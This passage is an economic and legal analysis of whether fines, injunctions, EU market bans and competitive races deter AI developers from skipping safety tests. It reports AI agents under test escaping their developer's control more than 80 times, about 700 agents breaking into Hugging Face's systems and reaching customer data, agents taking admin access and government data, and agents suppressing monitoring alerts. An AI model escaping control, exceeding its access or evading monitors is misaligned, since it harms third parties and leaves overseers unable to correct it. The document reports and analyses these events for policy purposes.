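Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, after it raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). They closed the first day 17% above the offer price, although US indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors evidently wanted the shares despite the incidents. But the incidents may still have lowered the offer price, which already reflected whatever investors thought of them.

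The next day the shares fell by more than 10% as investors sold AI companies generally, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*. Swings of that size would easily hide a reputational loss of 2%. To separate the two, researchers have to know how a share normally moves with the market. Armour and colleagues estimated this from 260 days of earlier trading, but by early December Anthropic had only about two weeks of trading data.

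Even with a longer record, it would be hard to tell why a company's shares fell after bad safety news. When Axios reported the employees' fears on 24 November, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (2026) told investors that the main risk was lost revenue from models the companies hold back, and that markets had so far treated safety concerns as "background noise". If the shares fall because investors expect a delayed release, the standard method will wrongly count the fall as lost trust. Managers who watch the share price might then conclude that investors punish delay more than they punish a missing test.

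## What court orders, market bans and other laws add

Courts and regulators can sometimes order a developer to stop selling a model until it has run a required test, as well as fine it for skipping the test. The developer then loses the sales that made skipping the test attractive, and investors dislike the delay. Such an order also costs a large company more than a small one, even if the law doesn't tie the maximum fine to turnover.

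### How an order takes away the gain

In the high case, a company like Anthropic gains $600 million by skipping a round of tests, nearly all of it from releasing the model four weeks early. A regulator that notices before the launch could remove the whole gain, without knowing its size, by blocking the release everywhere until the company has run the tests. The company would then save no time and still have to pay for the tests.

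No regulator would catch every breach in time. If b is the chance that it does, the developer breaks the law when

(1 − b) × g > p × F

If the regulator could not block releases and a breach had a one-in-ten chance of being fined, the fine would have to exceed $6 billion to deter the high-case breach. If the regulator blocked half of such releases in time, a fine of just over $3 billion would be enough. That is still about twice the estimated maximum EU fine for Anthropic in 2027.

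A court order that comes after the release cannot undo the early sales, although the court may also make the developer hand over the profits from them. But withdrawing a model can cost the developer more than releasing it late, because businesses that have built software on the model have to find another supplier and may not come back.

Disobeying an order brings further sanctions. California's Unfair Competition Law lets a court impose a penalty of up to $6,000 for each deliberate violation of an injunction. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately, but that adds up to only about $2.2 million a year. Contempt of court is the greater threat, because a judge can jail a person who refuses to obey an order until they comply. A company can give a manager a bonus that outweighs a personal fine, but few managers would accept jail in order to meet a release date.

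### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face's systems. The attack reportedly fell outside SB 53. On 16 November, Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) explains that the Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law covers interference with a community's shared rights.

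The complaint says about 700 AI agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face says the agents reached five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or data. The state focuses mostly on how OpenAI ran its tests. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

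The California Attorney General also accuses OpenAI of misleading people. The company had said that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but according to the complaint it did not follow its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. Xinhua reports that OpenAI told state investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. These incidents were not necessarily hacks, since an agent can escape its developer's control without harming anyone. But customers who had read that OpenAI's tests were strictly controlled would probably have wanted to know the larger figure.

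*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists several other serious incidents from the complaint, including one in which agents gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems and another in which they took data from Australian government websites. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems. In early October it reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

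OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major developer had identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for recognising when agents act against its instructions. He said it would keep working with the Attorney General's office.

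Some evidence supports the claim that the problem is common. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's. The evaluation group METR has told Congress that many leading developers mainly use other AI systems to monitor models under test, or restrain them with written instructions, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). A widespread practice can still be unlawful, but OpenAI could reasonably complain if a court made it adopt expensive safeguards that its competitors did not have to adopt.

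### What the state could win

The state wants up to $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law by each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for one violation of SB 53. To reach $1 billion, the court would have to count 200,000 violations by each defendant. The state could get closer to that number by counting misleading statements, as it did in the pelvic mesh case.

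California is also asking for restitution (the return of money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained) and disgorgement of any profits from the alleged violations. Those profits would be hard to calculate because OpenAI was not selling the experimental models that attacked Hugging Face. The state would have to show what the company gained by testing them with weaker safeguards, such as saved staff time or an earlier release of a later model. OpenAI lost billions of dollars in 2025 and could argue that it had no profits to surrender. The state could answer that a practice can be profitable even if the company loses money overall.

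The injunction could matter more than the penalties because it could make OpenAI's existing safeguards binding. OpenAI says it has added several since the attack, including stronger isolation for its research systems and wider monitoring of models during training and evaluation. For Astra, its next major model, it began monitoring everything the model did, including its written reasoning, and required an alignment evaluation before wider internal use. OpenAI adopted these safeguards before California sued, and without an injunction it could weaken them if they slowed its research too much.

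An injunction that required a specific test would close the loophole that lets a developer escape SB 53 by rewriting its framework. The company would have to persuade a judge to change the injunction before it could drop the test.

### Why California did not rely on SB 53

California's choice of general laws suggests that SB 53 was of little use to the state. Even if the state could have proved a violation of SB 53, it could have sought a larger maximum penalty but would have had no express power to make OpenAI change its testing. Bonta's office relied on a law with a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation, which suggests that it cared more about the court orders than about the penalty.

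The California Attorney General's office combines specific and general laws in other cases. Its *Complaint for Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2025) against the streaming company Sling TV cited California's privacy law alongside the Unfair Competition Law. The office could have put SB 53 in the caption of the OpenAI complaint in the same way if it had thought the law clearly applied.

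California's lawyers are familiar with the Unfair Competition Law. LawAI, a research group on law and AI, expects the state to use it to enforce AB 2013, a training-data disclosure law with no enforcement provision of its own. Other states also sue AI companies under general laws. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer-protection and nuisance law, among other grounds, and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026).

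The state may also lack enough evidence. To show that OpenAI departed from its framework, the state would need to know what the company did inside its testing systems, and it says OpenAI has not provided that information. The state could add an SB 53 claim later if it obtains the documents.

A third possibility is that California wants to avoid a constitutional fight. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI is challenging AB 2013 on free speech grounds, and Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling could undermine disclosure laws across the country. An SB 53 claim would let OpenAI raise the same argument. But there is no public evidence that this influenced Bonta's office, and the gap in SB 53's coverage is a simpler explanation. Three months earlier, OpenAI had asked California to close that gap.

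### OpenAI's request and the federal investigation

On 21 August, OpenAI's global affairs team asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for "potential serious incidents", according to the company's post, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI developer to ask for changes to the law.

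The request defined a serious incident fairly narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face would probably qualify, but an agent that only vandalised a public website might not. The changes Constantin lists also concern what the law covers, not the penalties for breaking it. If California adopted only those changes, a developer that failed to monitor its models would still face a penalty of at most $1 million per violation.

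A $1 million penalty is much less than the monitoring is likely to cost. OpenAI said its stronger security had required "substantial engineering work", according to Fortune (2026), and it paused some internal work on Astra until better controls were in place. The company started paying for these safeguards before any law required them, so the threat of a penalty was probably not its main reason.

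A federal order could have more effect. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible breaches of consumer-protection law. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reported that later that month the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and had said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

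The Commission generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It can obtain an order forbidding the practice and then seek more than $50,000 for each violation. Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019 was for breaking such an order. A developer that settled with the Commission and promised to test its models in a certain way could therefore risk far more by skipping the tests than it would under SB 53. But the Commission would first have to show, or the developer would have to accept, that the developer's statements to consumers were deceptive or its conduct was unfair. That would be harder to show if the developer had promised little and kept quiet about its testing.

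### Orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a more direct power over models. When the Commission considers it necessary and appropriate, it can ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

A restriction limits who can use the model or how. Anthropic already sells one model this way. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, Mythos 5.1 uses the same underlying model as the widely available Fable 5.1 but has different safeguards, and only members of trusted cybersecurity and life-sciences programmes can use it. The Commission could ask for similar limits when a developer has not tested a model for weapons-related abilities. Withdrawing a model stops further supply, while recalling it also takes it away from existing customers.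 A developer can do both by switching off access to a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

The cost of a month off the EU market depends on how much the developer sells there. About a third of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese news item on the company's listing documents. That third includes sales in Asia and elsewhere, so the next table uses an assumed EU share of 15% of total revenue. It also uses the October 2026 run rate and the earlier low and high cases for the revenue that a new model adds. The profit margin is 15% in the low case and 40% otherwise.

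| What the order covers | Yearly revenue worldwide | EU sales lost in a month | Profit lost in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the new model, low case | $2 billion | $25 million | $4 million |
| Only the new model, high case | $18 billion | $225 million | $90 million |
| All of the company's models | $81 billion | $1 billion | $405 million |

An order covering all the models would be a severe punishment. Within four months, the lost profit would exceed the $1.5 billion that the Commission might be able to fine Anthropic in 2027. Even an order against a single model would, in the high case, cost about $3 million a day, three times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

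But a month's ban on the new model alone would not deter either breach, even if the developer were certain to suffer it. In the low case, the company would gain $8 million from skipping the tests and lose $4 million. In the high case it would gain $600 million and lose $90 million. The reason is that the developer sells the model early all over the world, while the order affects only the EU. If e is the EU's share of sales and p the chance of an order, the ban has to last longer than

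weeks saved ÷ (p × e)

to cancel the profit from an earlier release. For a developer that saved four weeks, that is almost 27 weeks even if an order is certain, and more than a year if the chance is one in two. A newer model might have replaced the old one by then.

The table may understate the loss. Some customers would leave for good, and international companies might prefer a supplier they can use in every country. The developer would also have to keep paying for most of its computing power. Anthropic had $69.8 billion in purchase and lease commitments due in the year after September 2026, according to Sacra. However, a developer short of chips could recover some of the money by using the chips that had served European customers to serve customers elsewhere.

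The Commission could also end a ban as soon as the developer had run the tests, perhaps within weeks. This would make the ban a weak punishment for the original breach, but it would get the tests done. The developer could run them while the Commission was still investigating, to avoid losing sales.

Italy has shown that a market ban can produce quick results. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT there. It restored the service four weeks later, after telling users more about how it used their data, letting them object to that use, and adding an age check. These changes were much cheaper than a long delay to a new model, so the case is only modest evidence of how a developer would respond to an order that required extensive testing.

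If a provider refuses a request under Article 93, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of turnover. Refusing could be profitable if the fine were the only consequence. At the October run rate, and assuming the same 15% share and 40% margin, Anthropic would make about $4.9 billion a year in profit from EU sales, more than three times the estimated maximum fine. But the Commission would probably open further cases if the company kept refusing, and many European businesses would hesitate to buy a model that regulators had told the company to withdraw. A daily charge would be a simpler way to enforce the order.

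### Daily payments until a company complies

A recent amendment to the EU AI Act introduced such a charge, called a periodic penalty payment, in *Article 75c*. It covers only some AI systems, mainly those built on the provider's own general-purpose model, as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude app are. The AI Office can use the payments to make a company answer a formal request for information, submit to an inspection, take corrective action, or keep commitments that the Office has made binding.

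The payments can reach 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of disobedience. For a company with yearly turnover T, the maximum is

0.05 × T ÷ 365

The limit is probably 5% of average daily turnover, because the EU's Digital Services Act uses almost the same wording and the Commission describes that Act's limit this way. The wording could also mean 5% of a whole year's turnover every day.

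| Company and year of turnover | Maximum daily payment | Maximum after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $630,000 | $229 million |
| Anthropic, 2026 (estimate) | $6.8 million | $2.5 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $1.8 million | $654 million |
| Alphabet, 2025 | $55 million | $20 billion |

After 219 days, the payments would exceed the 3% maximum fine. They are best suited to conduct that a company can end quickly. If Anthropic withheld documents about the Claude app in 2027, it could owe up to $205 million after 30 days, and it could stop the amount from growing by handing them over. California accuses OpenAI of similar obstruction, but the state has to rely on a court to enforce its subpoenas.

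A daily payment is less effective when complying would mean giving up a large business. Suppose the AI Office ordered Anthropic to take the Claude app off the EU market, and the app brought in half of the company's EU sales. At the October run rate and a 40% margin, the app would earn about $6.7 million a day there, nearly the same as the maximum payment of $6.8 million. Because the maximum depends on the previous year's turnover, the company could make more by paying and staying on the market if sales grew during the year. The AI Office could also impose an ordinary fine for the breach itself.

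Article 75c does not cover the Article 55 duty to evaluate the most powerful models, which is the duty that matters most for testing. A breach of that duty can bring fines under Article 101 but not daily payments, so a developer that skipped the biologists' test would not face daily payments. The new article also seems not to cover a provider that sells its model only through other companies' products. The AI Office might still learn something about the testing while investigating an app built on the model, but it could not impose daily payments just to make the developer run the missing evaluation.

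### What holds courts and regulators back

Court orders can take a long time. California sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and a trial could take years. OpenAI released two new models between July and September, so an injunction against one model might come after the company had stopped selling it. An order about how the company tests all its models would stay relevant for longer. The state could ask for a preliminary injunction, which takes effect before the trial, but the judge would have to decide before seeing most of the evidence.

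Judges may also hesitate to tell a company how to build a complicated product. An injunction has to be specific enough for the company to know what it must do, so an order to maintain "adequate safeguards" would be too vague. The state would have to propose particular rules for isolating and monitoring models, and those rules could become outdated within months. OpenAI could argue that its new safeguards had already solved the problem. Even after a company loses a case, a court may choose a mild remedy. In September 2025 a federal judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, although he had found that it illegally maintained a monopoly in online search.

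European officials face political pressure too. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 over its advertising business, President Trump threatened a trade investigation that could have led to tariffs. Forcing a leading American model off the market would probably provoke a stronger reaction than a fine, because customers would notice immediately. A developer that expects the Commission to back down will worry less about a ban.

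The greatest obstacle to a sudden recall may be the disruption to customers that have done nothing wrong. Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, according to Sacra, and many smaller companies have built products on it. The Commission could reduce the disruption by stopping only new sales or by giving existing customers time to leave, but the developer would then keep more of its revenue. Sacra also notes that companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them. Where switching is easy, a recall harms customers less and the developer more, so the Commission can threaten one more credibly.

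An order is therefore most likely when the breach is clear and the remedy is limited, such as keeping a new model off the market for a month while the older ones stay on sale. Before launch, no customers depend on the new model. A regulator that can act then avoids several of these problems, but it has to learn about the missing test before the public has seen the model.

### A federal power to block models

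Congress has considered giving the US government the power to block AI models, and the details would determine how often the government could use it. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Outside evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

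A good argument for involving a court is that a judge would make it harder for a government to punish a company it dislikes by blocking its models. Anthropic has reason to worry about such retaliation after its dispute with the Department of War.

The requirement to prove an imminent catastrophe is harder to defend, because it helps developers that test too little. If a developer tests a model and finds that it can help someone make a biological weapon, the government can use the results in court. If the developer skips the test, there may be no evidence that the model is dangerous, so the government would probably lose. A law could instead let a court block a model when the developer has not run a required test. The government would then have to prove only that the developer had not run the test, and the developer could get the order lifted by running it.

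The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. If the final version stopped states from applying their general consumer and nuisance laws to AI development, California could no longer rely on the laws it is using to seek an injunction against OpenAI.

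## Whether a race between developers defeats the fines

Suppose two developers are competing for a market worth $100 billion in profit to the winner. If skipping a round of tests raises one company's chance of winning by a single percentage point, it gains $1 billion on average. Even on the high estimate, the tests cost only $50 million. The earlier high-case gain of $600 million included sales from an early release, calculated as if the developer had no rivals. With a one-in-ten chance of punishment, a fine would have to be $10 billion to cancel the $1 billion gain. Of the three companies compared earlier, only Alphabet faces an EU maximum that large.

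A race between developers can make almost any fine look too small to deter them. But the law usually applies to the rival as well, and if both companies have to test, neither falls behind the other by testing.

### Why a close race makes teams careless

Economists and philosophers have mostly studied this problem with mathematical models. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early example, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is given a random capability c between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

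A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing. In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety a little raises a team's chance of winning but makes its victory more dangerous. With n teams, the two effects balance at

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. If μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. A team in a crowded field is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous.

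When every team knows every team's capability, the gap between the top two limits how careful the winner can be. The leader always wins, but only by cutting its own safety enough that the second team can't overtake it by taking more risks. If the gap is Δ, the leader's safety level can be at most Δ/e. With e at 1, shrinking the lead from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers that maximum from 0.3 to 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. Extra teams increase the danger here too, because the top two are then closer on average.

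More teams can also lower the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks, but they rarely beat many rivals. When skill matters much more than haste (μ = 5) and e is 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

The model assumes a single prize, a single choice of safety level, and precautions that always slow development. Real developers release many AI models, sell to customers along the way, and can lead one month and trail the next. The model's percentages are therefore not estimates of real risk.

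Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race doesn't include fines, but they can be added. Suppose each team pays an expected penalty in proportion to the precautions it drops, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose also that μ (the importance of capability relative to risk-taking) and e (the enmity between teams) are both 1. Two teams will then maintain complete safety only if the expected penalty for dropping every precaution is at least half the value of winning. With five teams, it must be at least 80%. The fine needed in such a race therefore depends on the value of winning, and hardly at all on the cost of the tests.

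### Slowing down the companies that get caught

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds regulators to a model of a race between AI companies. A company that neglects safety develops faster but risks a disaster. Government-licensed private regulators decide whether to invest in good detection methods, and companies see that decision before they choose how to behave.

In this model, a company that gets caught has to slow to a fraction φ of a safe company's development speed rather than pay a fine. If φ is 0, it has to leave the race, and if φ is 1, it loses only its speed advantage. Bova and colleagues conclude that a lenient punishment is enough when the detection rate is high, but that a low rate requires a harsher one.

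In a simplified calculation, two careful companies can each expect half of the prize. Suppose a reckless company facing a careful one can expect 60%, even after allowing for the risk of a disaster.

- If a caught company has to leave the race, a detection probability above one in six is enough to make recklessness unprofitable.
- If it has to work at half speed, it still wins one race in three, and the probability must exceed 37.5%.
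- If it only loses its speed advantage, it still gets half of the prize, so even near-certain detection is not enough.

The earlier illustration put the overall chance of punishment at about 11%, which would be too low even for the harshest of these.

Bova and colleagues suggest a detection rate of about 0.6. They got this figure by plotting disaster risk against the speed advantage from neglecting safety and drawing two lines. One marks where companies that copy their most successful competitors settle on safe behaviour. The other marks where safe behaviour gives the companies the highest combined payoff, which the model treats as society's preference. Between the lines, companies are reckless although society would prefer them to be safe. Better detection moves the first line towards the second, and when φ is 0.5 they roughly meet at a detection rate of 0.6. Higher rates would also deter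 risks that society wants companies to take.

The 0.6 detection rate is a target derived from the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured a real regulator achieving it. The calculation also leaves out harm to the public. When Bova and colleagues added large public harms to the model, higher detection rates became worthwhile.

The paper also warns against paying regulators only for the breaches they catch. Companies behave well when inspection is good, so good inspectors would earn nothing and stop investing in better methods, and companies would become reckless again. In the model, paying regulators by default and taking the money back if they missed a breach worked better.

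Some newer models include financial penalties, but they offer little guidance on how large a fine would need to be. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) assumes that large enough fines produce perfect enforcement, which is the point in dispute. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that well-designed private liability can deter companies from releasing unsafe AI even when the disaster would be existential.

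### How a fine can make testing safer for business

If the two companies competing for $100 billion in the earlier example are evenly matched, a company that skips the tests while its rival runs them raises its chance of winning from 50% to 51%. If both skip the tests, their chances stay equal. The tests cost $50 million. Each company that skips them costs both companies $200 million on average, because an accident could damage the whole industry's sales.

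The table shows what company A can expect, and the same applies to company B with the roles swapped. The last column assumes an expected penalty of $900 million for skipping the tests.

| Company A | Company B | A's payoff without a fine | A's payoff with the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Tests | $49.95 billion | $49.95 billion |
| Skips | Tests | $50.80 billion | $49.90 billion |
| Tests | Skips | $48.75 billion | $48.75 billion |
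| Skips | Skips | $49.60 billion | $48.70 billion |

Without a fine, A does $850 million better if it skips testing, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both skip and each expects $49.60 billion. With the fine, each company does better by testing, whatever the other does. Both then test, neither pays a penalty, and each expects $350 million more than it did without the law. A company can therefore gain from a law that makes everyone test, even if it would lose $850 million by testing alone.

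But the fine required is no lower when the rival obeys the law. A company that expects its rival to test still gains $850 million by cheating. The fine has to exceed $1.7 billion if the chance of punishment is one in two, and $8.5 billion if it is one in ten. A $1 million American penalty would barely change the figures in the table.

The EU's turnover-based fines could also affect rivals unequally. If a developer that skipped the tests had a one-in-ten chance of receiving the maximum fine, skipping would cost Alphabet $1.2 billion on average, because its maximum is $12.1 billion, so it would test. Skipping would cost Anthropic only $150 million on average, based on its estimated maximum for 2027, so it would skip the tests and gain an advantage over Alphabet.

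Each company's expectations about the other matter more if falling behind also drives away staff and investors. If that costs a company another $2 billion, A gains $850 million by skipping the tests when B runs them, but $2.85 billion when B skips them too. With an expected penalty of $1 billion, each company will do what it expects the other to do, so both could test or both could skip. A well-publicised first fine could change the outcome by changing those expectations.

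Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found a similar pattern in a model without fines. Two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed g, measured as a share of the fastest possible development. If AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both companies' profits. Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and λ the disaster risk from racing. When λ is below

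(1 − g) × (α − β)

racing is an equilibrium, and the companies cannot sustain a permanent slowdown from a level start. When λ is above (1 − g) × α, a careful pace is an equilibrium and unrestrained racing is not. Between the two values, either can happen. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, that range runs from 0.5 to 1.

In the middle range, each company can hold back because it knows that if it cheats, its rival will start racing. This works only if the rival notices the cheating soon enough. A company that hides its internal models can build a lead before its rival responds, so Fudenberg and Koh see a role for outside evaluators who work inside the companies. These evaluators would also give the state better evidence for a fine.

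Armstrong and colleagues had found the opposite, that knowing about rivals' capabilities increases the danger. The results probably differ because the teams in their model choose once and cannot respond to a rival's later move. Transparency may also stop helping near the end of a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, verification slows the race during development but makes the final stage less stable.

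Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond more to their rivals than to their own risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half, but unsafe choices increased the player's own risk of a setback at the end. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe option. The most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was whether the opponent had just made one. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was weaker.

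If companies behave the same way, getting one to test could encourage the others to do so, and a larger fine might achieve less than the payoff table suggests. But the findings about opponents came from exploratory analysis after the planned tests had found nothing. A setback in a game is also a poor substitute for a fine that a company's lawyers and directors can study for months.

### How strong the pressure looked in 2026

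In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. According to the statement, every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and that Altman had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials.

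Anthropic had said a month earlier that a meaningful slowdown would require several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop on the same terms and verify that the others had stopped, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. These are the views one would expect from companies that would rather have every developer test than none, but do not want to test alone. OpenAI's request for a stricter SB 53 fits the same explanation.

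A company that blames its rivals for its own haste can be making a self-serving excuse. Calls to slow down can be self-serving too. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. The leading company benefits if everyone slows down.

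Companies' actions are better evidence. OpenAI paused training after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios. In November, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and to delay the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks (Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*). No law required either commitment, so competition had not made restraint impossible.

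Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the one Anthropic adopted alone. The difference roughly measures how much rivalry shortens precautions, although he may also be asking for more than he expects to get. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, which suggests that investors did not mind the delay, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

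### Rivals beyond the law's reach

Bova and colleagues assume that regulators affect all companies equally, and they acknowledge that their model does not hold if some countries do not regulate. The real laws have such gaps. A Chinese developer with no European assets could refuse to pay an EU fine, and the American penalties do not apply to rivals with revenue below $500 million.

Suppose that the law can't reach company B, and B skips its tests. With an expected penalty of $900 million, A still does slightly better by testing ($48.75 billion) than by skipping the tests ($48.70 billion). But A is $850 million worse off than it would be without the law, and the public still faces the risk from B's model. A therefore has a strong reason to lobby for a lower fine, and legislators have a reason to listen. If falling behind costs A another $2 billion, the $900 million penalty no longer deters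 A from skipping the tests too.

American developers take this problem seriously. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if American laws slowed American companies. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) notes that cheaper Chinese models with downloadable weights are also eroding American companies' commercial edge.

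A few weeks of testing can decide the race only if a rival is close behind. Anthropic says in a policy paper about AI leadership in 2028 that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power. If an American company is six months ahead of its nearest Chinese competitor, a four-week round of tests uses up less than a sixth of that lead. Competition with China is therefore a weak reason to skip a short test, though a better reason to avoid a long pause.

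### A lead too small to risk

Leading American developers may be only weeks apart, which makes any delay more expensive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models a race between two countries, gives the leader's chance of winning when both hold back as

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

Here Δ is the size of the lead and σ measures how much luck could still change the result. The formula can also describe two companies. Suppose σ is 26 weeks and testing takes four weeks. If the companies are level and only one tests, its chance of winning falls from 50% to about 46%, and its expected winnings from the $100 billion prize fall by $3.8 billion. If the company that tests leads by a year, its chance falls from about 88% to 86%, and its expected winnings fall by $1.7 billion.

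If the chance of punishment were one in ten, the fine would have to be about $38 billion in the first case and $17 billion in the second. Both are more than Alphabet's EU maximum. A fine is least likely to work when the companies are level, which is also when Armstrong and colleagues expect the least safety. Shorter tests would help, because the loss falls almost in proportion to the delay. If testing took one week, a company in a level race would lose slightly less than $1 billion.

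### Penalties that arrive after the race

A company will also discount a fine if it thinks the race will be over before it has to pay. Let w be the chance that the race ends first and the fine no longer matters to the company. The company then breaks the law when

g > p × (1 − w) × F

If w is 60% and the chance of punishment is otherwise one in ten, the fine in the payoff table has to exceed $21 billion instead of $8.5 billion.

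Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He did not say that the race would end then, but a manager who believes that the first such model will give its owner a permanent lead has little reason to worry about a fine in 2032, when the European Commission could still be punishing a breach from 2027. The harm could also come before the fine. Amodei worried in September that a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

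Winning the race would not necessarily cancel the fine, though. If the winner's yearly turnover reached $1 trillion, the EU maximum would be $30 billion. A company that saw a one in two chance of winning, and a one in ten chance of paying that fine if it won, would expect to lose $1.5 billion, more than the $850 million it gains by skipping the tests. This would deter the company only if it believed that the Commission could still collect from the most powerful company in the world. A company that lost the race might have no money left to pay a fine.

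Faster decisions would reduce the fine required. If the Commission could punish half of all breaches within a few months, before either company had won the race, a fine of just over $1.7 billion would be enough to make both companies test. That is slightly more than the estimated maximum fine for Anthropic in 2027.
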